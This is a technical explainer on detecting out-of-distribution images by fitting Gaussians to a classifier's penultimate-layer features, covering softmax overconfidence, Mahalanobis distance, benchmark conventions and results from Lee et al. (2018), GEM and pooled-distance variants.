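# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by fitting Gaussians to a network's penultimate-layer features

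## Out-of-distribution inputs, network features and how detectors are judged

An image classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its builders usually assume that every later input will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. In practice, some inputs come from other distributions. These are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). OOD detection is the task of telling the two apart, so that a system can pass an unfamiliar input to a person, move to a safe state or decline to answer. One popular, simple method takes the numbers that a trained network computes just before its final layer,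 fits Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to those numbers on ID data, and flags any new input whose numbers fall too far from the fit.

For images, "another distribution" usually means other classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, treat a picture as OOD if it contains no object from any training class, even in the background. A blurry photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a classifier trained on dogs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, take the same view because a human annotator would still label the picture "dog". But they found that many detectors are likely to flag such pictures as OOD.

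### Why a classifier answers anyway

ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has a class for bagels but none for donuts. A classifier trained on it cannot answer "donut" or "none of these". Bitterwolf and colleagues showed 100 photographs of donuts to a vision transformer, a common type of image network, which tended to classify them as bagels. The best detector in their study, applied to this network and set to accept 95% of genuine ImageNet pictures, also accepted 84% of the donuts.

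The trouble starts in the last step of the network. For each of its $C$ classes the network computes a number called a logit, $o_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{o_k}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so none is left for an unknown class. They also depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the leading class 99.3%, whether the logits are 6 and 1 or −20 and −25. An input with weak evidence for both classes can therefore get as high a probability as a clear example of one of them.

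Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that similar overconfidence is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits grow linearly with the multiplier and the top probability tends to one. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two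 classes share the same linear function in any region. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit.

Softmax confidence is still useful for ranking inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a very simple OOD detector that flags an input when its highest class probability is low. In the experiment with noise, a randomly chosen digit got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time, because 91% is low for a real digit. This score, the maximum softmax probability, became the field's standard baseline. Seven years later, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on a wide range of networks and found that many of the methods had difficulty beating it consistently.

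### The features underneath

In a classifier of this kind, an encoder that makes up nearly the whole network turns the input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of $d$ numbers, called the penultimate-layer features or pre-logit features. The rest is a single linear layer, which computes the logits as $o = Wh + b$, where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned. In SwinV2-B, a transformer that appears often in this literature, $d$ is 1,024.

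The linear layer can discard much of the information in the features. If a network has 1,024 features and ten classes, the features can change in at least 1,014 independent directions without changing any logit. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only along those directions, no score computed from the logits, including softmax confidence, can reveal the difference. A detector that uses the features directly might detect it.

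The detectors covered here are post-hoc, or training-free, meaning that an engineer adds them to a trained network without changing its weights. Müller and Hein (2025) prefer them in *Mahalanobis++* for a practical reason: the best results come from models pretrained on large datasets, some of which are not public, so changing the training is usually impractical. These detectors still need data, because fitting a Gaussian requires running many ID examples through the network and keeping statistics of their features.

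### A Gaussian in many dimensions

A Gaussian distribution over vectors of length $d$ has two parameters. The mean $\mu$ is its centre. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, elsewhere, a measure of how each pair of features varies together. The logarithm of the density at a feature vector $h$ is

$$\log p(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma \;-\; \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

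The last two terms are the same for every input. Everything that depends on the input sits in the first, and without its factor of −½ that term is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Papers on OOD detection mostly call the squared Mahalanobis distance just the "Mahalanobis distance". For a single Gaussian, ranking inputs by this distance is equivalent to ranking them by density. The usual detector fits one Gaussian per class and scores an input by its smallest distance to any class. This is equivalent to ranking by the highest class density only if the classes share a covariance matrix, because otherwise the $\log\det\Sigma$ term differs between classes.

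A change of axes shows what the distance does. Rotate the coordinates so that they follow the directions in which the data vary independently of each other (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$). Write $u_i$ for the input's deviation from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ for the variance of the data in that direction. Then

$$M(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Mahalanobis distance is much more sensitive to movement in directions where ID data hardly vary. Suppose the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A deviation of 10 adds 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first direction and 100 in the second, while straight-line distance treats the two deviations alike.

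The same formula gives the distribution of the distance for ID inputs if the features are Gaussian and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are known exactly. The $d$ values $u_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ are then independent standard normal variables, and $M$ is the sum of their squares, so $M$ follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so $M$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$.

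For $d = 1{,}024$ that means an average of 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, and 95% of ID inputs fall below roughly 1,100. A typical ID input lies this far from the centre because it deviates a little in most of the thousand or so directions, and the contributions add up. If real features followed this law, flagging every input above 1,100 would flag about 5% of ID inputs. But real features may not follow it, and in several strong networks, including SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that the lengths of the feature vectors vary far more than the fitted Gaussians imply.

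### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score measures how suspicious an input looks, and the detector flags the input when the score reaches the threshold. Many papers flip the sign so that a high score means a familiar input, but the detector works the same way. Most research concerns the score. The threshold sets the trade-off between flagging in-distribution inputs and missing out-of-distribution ones.

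The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Moving the threshold to lower one generally raises the other, so a fair comparison has to fix one of them. By convention, researchers set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which makes the false alarm rate 5%, and then report the miss rate. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 51.9% with softmax confidence and 27.5% with Mahalanobis distance. Miss rates varied widely between OOD classes. With Mahalanobis distance, the rate was 0% for California pitcher plants and 98% for Galápagos fur seals, which the network tended to classify as sea lions.

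This quantity is usually called FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is easy to misread. Most papers count ID as the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of ID inputs accepted, and a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. FPR95 is therefore the share of OOD inputs missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, not the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues state the reverse convention, with OOD as positive. Taken literally, their FPR@95 would be the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which class each paper treats as positive.

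AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and swapping the positive and negative classes leaves the value unchanged. AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for ranking methods but a drawback for anyone who has to run a detector. The two measures can disagree about which detector is better. With a pretrained SwinV2-B, Bitterwolf and colleagues got a slightly higher AUROC from Mahalanobis distance (88.0%) than from softmax confidence (86.3%). At 95% acceptance, however, Mahalanobis distance missed 62.8% of OOD inputs, while softmax confidence missed 51.1%.

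Neither the AUROC nor the miss rate describes how well a detector works in use. Researchers who report the miss rate set the threshold so that exactly 95% of the ID test images pass, then judge the detector on those same images, but an operator has to fix the threshold before the inputs arrive. The fraction of flags that are right also depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 inputs are OOD and that the detector has a 5% false alarm rate and a 27.5% miss rate. It will raise about 495 false alarms and catch about 73 OOD inputs, so only about one flag in eight will be right. A different proportion of OOD inputs would change that fraction but not the AUROC or the miss rate.

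### The benchmarks

To build a benchmark, researchers take one dataset as ID and several others as OOD. The oldest line-ups use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, often against SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. *OpenOOD* (2022) set out to standardise such pairings, and it sorted the OOD sets into two groups. Near OOD differs from the training data in meaning only, while far OOD also looks different in style or subject. CIFAR-100 is near for a CIFAR-10 classifier, since both contain pictures of particular objects, and SVHN is far. The second version, by Zhang and colleagues, extended the scheme to ImageNet:

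| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The boundary between near and far datasets is less firm than it appears in the table. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped those datasets by how hard they were to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses a separate image-and-text model to measure distances between datasets and sorts them into three groups. SVHN is only "mid" for the CIFAR datasets but "far" for TinyImageNet.

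Still, a detector's gain over the baseline can differ greatly between near and far OOD. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-hoc method raised far-OOD AUROC from the softmax baseline's 85.2% to 95.7%. The best near-OOD result was 78.2%, against 76.0% for the baseline.

Some of the apparent difficulty came from faulty test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and found objects from the training classes in 59.5% of those from Places and 25.6% of those from Textures. A detector that correctly treats such an image as in-distribution is scored as having missed an OOD input. On one contaminated set, more than 85% of a strong detector's recorded misses did contain an object from the training classes. Cleaning the sets improved the results for Mahalanobis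 distance more than those for softmax confidence, so the contamination hid part of the Gaussian method's advantage. SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets in the table's last row, had objects from the training classes in 41.6% of the images inspected, so averages over that row probably understate how well good detectors perform.

Their replacement, NINCO (for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked each image by hand. Detectors now do much better on it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports a best miss rate of 16.9% on NINCO, for Mahalanobis++, a variant that scales every feature vector to length one before measuring distance. The same paper introduces a harder set of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set, on which the best miss rate is 65.0%, again for Mahalanobis++. A low miss rate on NINCO is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector handles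 the hardest unfamiliar inputs.

### Three jobs for in-distribution data

A detector needs ID examples as fitting data to estimate the mean and covariance, as calibration data to set the threshold, and as evaluation data to measure how often it raises a false alarm. The evaluation data are also used with OOD examples to measure how well the detector separates ID from OOD inputs.

Benchmarks do not use separate images for fitting, calibration and evaluation. The CIFAR-10 set-up of Zhang and colleagues uses the 50,000 training images both to train the network and to fit a Gaussian detector. It uses 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, together with some OOD images that an operator might not have, to tune a method's adjustable settings, and the other 9,000 for evaluation. It sets aside no images for calibration, because the threshold used to compute the miss rate comes from the evaluation images.

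That does no harm when comparing scores, but it can't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have worked. An operator also can't just calibrate on the fitting data. The mean and covariance are computed from those points, so they tend to lie closer to the fit than new ID inputs do. A threshold set on them will be too low and will flag more than the nominal 5% of new ID inputs.

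## The case for fitting one Gaussian per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Each class's Gaussian has its own mean, and all the classes share one covariance matrix, called a tied covariance.

Lee and colleagues started from the fact that softmax confidence can be high even for inputs far from all the training data. A distance in feature space would expose such inputs, provided it reflects how in-distribution features spread. To justify using Gaussians, they cited an old result in statistics that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax layer computes.

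### From Gaussian classes to a softmax layer

Suppose that class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the data and that its features follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Write $M_c(h)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance from $h$ to $\mu_c$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ for an input with features $h$:

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{\pi_c \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}M_c(h)}}{\sum_{k} \pi_k \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}M_k(h)}}$$

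The constant in front of each Gaussian density has already cancelled, because it depends only on $d$ and $\Sigma$. Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}M_c(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ does not involve the class. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every part of the denominator, so it cancels as well. What remains is

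$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top h + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top h + b_k}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

This is a softmax over linear logits, the same form as the last layer of a standard classifier. Statisticians call the resulting classifier linear discriminant analysis.

The cancellation depends on the tied covariance. If each class had its own matrix $\Sigma_c$, the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}h$ would differ between classes and stay in the logits, making them quadratic in $h$, which a linear layer cannot compute. One of the paper's reviewers at NIPS 2018, where it was published, asked why every class should have the same covariance matrix. The derivation gives a reason based on the form of the last layer, but no evidence about the data.

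The same algebra explains what a distance can add to softmax confidence. Rearranging the terms gives

$$M_c(h) = h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - 2\,(w_c^\top h + b_c) + 2\log\pi_c$$

If the classes are equally common, the distance to the nearest class is $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ minus twice the largest logit, plus a constant. Softmax probabilities do not depend on $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, so an unusual feature vector can make that term very large without changing them.

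### Why the reverse does not follow

Lee and colleagues argued in the other direction, from a trained softmax layer to Gaussian features. They wrote only that the features "might also follow" such a distribution, and they were right to be cautious, because a trained softmax layer does not imply Gaussian features.

A softmax classifier models $p(c \mid h)$, the probability of each class given the features. It leaves open how common each feature vector is, which is $p(h)$. Take the probabilities from any softmax layer and combine them with any distribution over features whatsoever. Bayes' rule then yields class distributions

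$$p(h \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(c)}$$

that fit the layer perfectly. They can be lopsided, have several peaks or have heavy tails. The teaching notes in Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* draw the same contrast. Logistic regression, which is a softmax classifier with two classes, makes no assumption about the distribution of its inputs, whereas linear discriminant analysis assumes a mixture of Gaussians. An OOD detector of this kind needs $p(h)$, so the softmax layer is silent on exactly the part that matters.

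A counterexample from the lecture notes of Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, makes this concrete. Let the single feature be a count $x$ that follows a Poisson distribution, with mean $\lambda_0$ in one class and $\lambda_1$ in the other. The probability of a count is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x/x!$, and in the ratio of the two classes the $x!$ cancels. For equally common classes the log-odds are

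$$\log\frac{p(1 \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = x\log\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$$

which is linear in $x$. A logistic classifier is exactly right for these data, and nothing about them is Gaussian.

The Gaussian assumption needs evidence from real features, and Lee and colleagues offered two kinds. The first is a two-dimensional plot in which the ten CIFAR-10 classes form separate clusters. The second is an experiment in which they replaced the softmax decision of a 34-layer ResNet with a rule that picks the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy stayed about the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They found this striking because classifiers that model each class's distribution usually do much worse than softmax classifiers when trained from scratch.

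But matching accuracy is weak evidence for a detector. The choice of nearest class depends only on differences between distances, and $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ drops out of those differences. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) showed that classification accuracy depended on very few directions in the 512-dimensional feature space of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. A logistic regression on the nine directions with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as one on all 512. One on the other 503 reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet those 503 directions supply nearly all the terms in the Mahalanobis sum.

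Kamoi and Kobayashi also called the tied covariance unreasonable. A softmax layer compares feature vectors with class weights by inner products, so the direction of a feature vector largely decides its class. The classes therefore tend to spread out from the origin like spokes, each long in its own direction, but a tied covariance gives every class the same shape and orientation. In their example, a digit classifier restricted to two features, the fitted ellipses visibly fail to match the classes.

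The detector can still be useful if the features are not Gaussian, because detection requires only that OOD inputs tend to get larger distances than ID inputs. But the case for it has to rest on detection results rather than on the derivation.

### The algorithm and its cost

Fitting and scoring take five steps:

1. Run the $N$ labelled training examples through the network and record the features $h_i$ and the class $y_i$ of each.
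2. Average the features of each class, which has $N_c$ examples, to get its mean: $\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i$.
3. Subtract from every example the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the remainders: $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\hat\mu_c)(h_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top$.
4. Invert $\hat\Sigma$.
5. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean and keep the smallest: $M_{\min}(h) = \min_c\,(h-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_c)$. Flag the input if this reaches the threshold.

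Subtracting each example's own class mean keeps the differences between classes out of the covariance, whereas fitting a single Gaussian to all the classes would include them. The inversion in step 4 fails if the features do not vary in some direction, and becomes unstable if they barely vary. The open-source library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*) guards against this by adding one millionth to every diagonal entry of the covariance before inverting it.

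That library also leaves out the division by $N$ in step 3. This has practically no effect on the ranking of inputs, but it shrinks the squared distances by a factor of $N$, and the code then halves them. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a squared distance of 512 becomes about 0.005, so a chi-square threshold applied to these scores would accept every input.

A NIPS reviewer noted that the paper did not discuss memory or computation. Both are modest when all classes share one covariance matrix. The detector then stores $C$ means of length $d$ and one $d \times d$ matrix. For SwinV2-B on ImageNet-1K, with $C = 1{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}024$, that is about 2.1 million numbers, or 8 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A separate covariance matrix for each class would take about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes, and each matrix would have to be estimated from only that class's examples.

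An efficient implementation can score inputs using the expansion of $M_c(h)$ above. It computes $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ once per input and then one inner product per class, which takes roughly $d^2 + Cd$ multiplications, again about 2 million. The pytorch-ood code multiplies by the full inverse matrix for every class, which takes about a billion multiplications, still fewer than the network needs to process one image. Step 1, a pass over the entire training set, takes the most computation.

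Keeping separate class means also lets an engineer add a new class without retraining, by computing its mean and updating the covariance. Lee and colleagues tested this by starting with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and adding the others one at a time. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. Their classifier reached 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained on a small store of old examples.

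### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes. The class means are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and the tied covariance has variance 4 in the first feature, variance 0.25 in the second and no correlation. An input at $(2,0)$ and another at $(0,2)$ are both a straight-line distance of 2 from their nearest class mean.

The input at $(2,0)$ is halfway between the classes, and its squared Mahalanobis distance to either mean is $2^2/4 = 1$. For the input at $(0,2)$, the squared distance to the nearer mean is $2^2/0.25 = 16$. If the classes are Gaussian, about 61% of a class's own members lie further from its mean by this measure than $(2,0)$ does, and only about one in 3,000 lies further than $(0,2)$.

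A detector based on softmax confidence would rank the two inputs the other way round, flagging the ordinary one first. Leaving out the shared $\log\pi_c$, the formulas for $w_c$ and $b_c$ give logits of 0 for the first class and $h_1 - 2$ for the second, where $h_1$ is the first feature. At the ordinary input, $(2,0)$, both logits are 0, so confidence is 50%. At the strange input, $(0,2)$, they are 0 and −2, which gives the first class 88%. The second feature has zero weight in both logits, so it cannot affect confidence.

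Softmax confidence also fails along the feature the classifier does use. An input at $(12,0)$ has a squared distance of 16 from the second mean, the same as $(0,2)$ has from the first. The logits at $(12,0)$ differ by 10, so the confidence there is above 99.99%. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) illustrates the same problem with two classes on a line, where confidence approaches 100% as an input moves outwards past either mean.

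An input that falls between two classes can still need flagging, though the example assumes otherwise. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, trained a network to classify gender from photographs of 26-year-olds and then tested it on younger faces, down to age one. The features moved into the gap between the two classes. Detectors based on softmax confidence caught the change, but Mahalanobis distance mostly missed it because an input moving away from one class was moving closer to the other.

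They found the opposite with a network trained on book reviews from 2005 to judge whether a review was positive or negative. The features of later reviews moved away from the boundary between the classes, and the network's confidence rose. Only Mahalanobis distance detected the shift, while softmax scores did worse than chance. Neither experiment included OOD inputs in the sense of unknown classes, but the features of an unknown class could also fall near the boundary or far from it.

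### Nearest class or whole mixture

Lee and colleagues say their score measures the log probability density of the input. Whether that is correct depends on which density they mean. With a tied covariance, $-\tfrac{1}{2}M_{\min}(h)$ is the log density under the nearest class's Gaussian, up to a constant.

The density of ID data as a whole is the mixture $p(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\,p(h \mid c)$, to which every class contributes. If the classes are equally common, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

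$$S(h) = \log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{-\frac{1}{2}M_c(h)}$$

Morteza and Li proposed this as a detector under the name GEM. They proved that thresholding $S$ gives the same decisions as thresholding the true density if the classes are Gaussian, share a covariance and are equally common. Under those assumptions, the nearest-class distance is not an exact substitute, and they call it suboptimal, though it coincides with $S$ when there is only one class. If some classes are more common than others, each class's term needs the weight $\pi_c$.

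How much the difference matters can be worked out. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most $C$ times that term, so

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}M_{\min}(h) \;\le\; S(h) \;\le\; -\tfrac{1}{2}M_{\min}(h) + \log C$$

On the scale of squared distances, the gap is at most $2\log C$, which is 4.6 for ten classes and 13.8 for a thousand. It reaches this maximum only when an input is equally far from every class. By comparison, the squared distances of ID inputs with 512 Gaussian features would have a standard deviation of 32. In the worked example, $S$ is 0.19 at $(2,0)$, where the nearest class alone gives −0.5, and −7.87 at $(0,2)$, where the nearest class alone gives −8. The mixture raises the score more at $(2,0)$ because that input lies halfway between two classes, but the ranking does not change.

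Real features behave the same way. Morteza and Li averaged the miss rate at 95% acceptance over six OOD datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average was 37.21% with the mixture and 36.96% with the nearest class. For one trained on CIFAR-100, it was 57.03% and 57.01%. They took the nearest-class figures from an earlier paper, so differences this small mean little. The mixture has better theoretical support, but choosing it appears to make no practical difference.

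### The 2018 results and two additions

The experiment that made the method well known used a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the OOD set. Lee and colleagues compared their detector with softmax confidence and with ODIN, the leading method at the time. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax and slightly changes each input image to raise the softmax confidence. The table shows the share of OOD images each detector caught (100% minus the miss rate) while accepting 95% of ID images.

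| Detector | OOD images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| with input perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with all layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain score was clearly better than softmax confidence but clearly worse than ODIN. The record result came from two additions to fitting Gaussians to penultimate-layer features.

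Input perturbation changes the image before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class $\hat c$, computes how the distance to it responds to each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the distance:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M_{\hat c}(x)\big)$$

The method then scores the altered image. For small $\varepsilon$, the distance falls by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Perturbation therefore helps if ID images have larger gradients than OOD images, because their distances fall further and the gap widens. Lee and colleagues reported that it widened the gap in their experiments but did not explain why, and a NIPS reviewer criticised the omission. Perturbation also slows each decision, because the network has to compute a gradient and then process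 the image a second time.

The layer ensemble applies the same method at several depths. Lee and colleagues took the output at the end of each block of the network and averaged it over image positions to get one number per channel. For each layer they fitted class means and a tied covariance, which gave a distance $M_\ell$, and their final score was a weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. They looked beyond the last layer because in a DenseNet (another convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN (photographs of scenes) from ID images better than the final features did.

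The softmax derivation applies only to the features that feed the softmax layer, so it does not support this addition. The same NIPS reviewer doubted that features are Gaussian except very deep in a network. The ensemble's good results therefore suggest that distances can be useful even where the original justification does not apply.

### Tuning on OOD images

Both additions need tuning. Lee and colleagues picked the perturbation's $\varepsilon$ from eleven candidates between 0 and 0.2, and learned the ensemble's weight for each layer with a logistic regression. For both they used a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, and the OOD images came from the same dataset used to test the detector. A detector tested on house numbers, for example, had already been tuned on 1,000 images of house numbers. ODIN's settings were also chosen using OOD images.

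The NIPS reviewer objected that with such knowledge the task becomes a "typical toy problem of two class classification". An operator who had a thousand examples of the coming OOD inputs could train a classifier to recognise them, but OOD detection is difficult because nobody has those examples in advance.

Lee and colleagues had anticipated the problem and ran a second version of the experiments without OOD images. As substitutes they used adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to increase the classifier's error. They made these with a standard one-step attack called FGSM, so the procedure needs nothing beyond ID data and the network. The effect of the switch varied a great deal with the OOD dataset:

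| ID data, OOD data (ResNet) | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The figures are again the percentage of OOD images detected when 95% of in-distribution images are accepted. For the CIFAR-10 network, the substitute barely lowered detection on two datasets but lowered it by about 20 points on the third. For the CIFAR-100 network, it lowered detection by 20 to 50 points. ODIN's detection rate also fell. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, for example, it dropped from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% for plain softmax confidence.

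Lee and colleagues remark that the Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images still outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images, which is true for 15 of the 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset they tested. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD set. One of them is the pairing behind the well-known 96.4%, where the Mahalanobis detector tuned this way scores 75.8% and ODIN scores 86.6%.

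Later users of the method have mostly answered the criticism by dropping the parts that need tuning. Park and colleagues argued that choosing settings on one OOD dataset biases a detector towards that dataset, so they used the penultimate layer alone or summed the distances from all layers with equal weights. The Mahalanobis detector in pytorch-ood scores the features of one layer, without perturbation or learned weights. A separate detector adds perturbation, with a default $\varepsilon$ of 0.002. The simple version's only setting is the threshold, and it can run on stored features without the original images.

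For the simplified method, which uses only the penultimate layer, the relevant 2018 figure is 54.5%, not 96.4%. Morteza and Li's GEM also uses only that layer. Averaged over six OOD sets, it missed 57.0% of OOD images on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.4% for softmax confidence and 73.6% for the energy score, which is the log-sum-exp of the network's logits. On CIFAR-10, the energy score did slightly better than GEM, missing 33.0% against 37.2%, while softmax confidence missed 51.0%.

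## The case for using all classes together: pooled and relative distances

A detector with one Gaussian per class needs class labels for its fitting data. Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the labels and fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all ten CIFAR-10 classes together. Against SVHN's house numbers, this pooled Gaussian reached an AUROC of 93.92%, the same as one Gaussian per class. Ren, Fort and colleagues tested the pooled distance on a harder task in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it scored 52.88%, barely above chance. However, subtracting the pooled distance from the class distance gave a better detector than the class distance alone.

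These results make sense only once it is clear which directions in feature space separate OOD inputs from ID ones.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term $u_i^2/\lambda_i$ for each eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The variance $\lambda_i$ is the average of $u_i^2$ over the fitting data, so every term averages 1 on those data, whether $\lambda_i$ is large or small.

OOD inputs stand out in a direction if the term for that direction is typically well above 1 for them. Kamoi and Kobayashi call the sum with some terms left out a partial Mahalanobis distance. Comparing partial distances shows which terms are useful for detection.

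### Signal in directions the classifier ignores

Kamoi and Kobayashi took the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and subtracted the nearest class mean from each input's features. A handful of directions then held nearly all the variance. SVHN images were more spread out than CIFAR-10 images even along the directions that held very little of it. To test how much this mattered, they computed the distance using only the first nine directions, an arbitrary cutoff that kept about 70% of the variance.

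| Score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class, all directions | 93.92% |
| One Gaussian per class, directions 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| One Gaussian per class, directions 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Pooled Gaussian, all directions | 93.92% |
| Pooled Gaussian, directions 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Straight-line distance from the mean | 89.33% |

Dropping the nine directions with the most variance did not make detection worse. Detection using only those nine was slightly worse than detection using straight-line distance, which depends mostly on the same few directions.

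A logistic regression had reached only 20.5% accuracy on pooled directions 10 to 512, yet these directions detected house numbers as well as the full set did. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis score does not measure the classifier's confidence, although Lee and colleagues had derived it from a softmax classifier.

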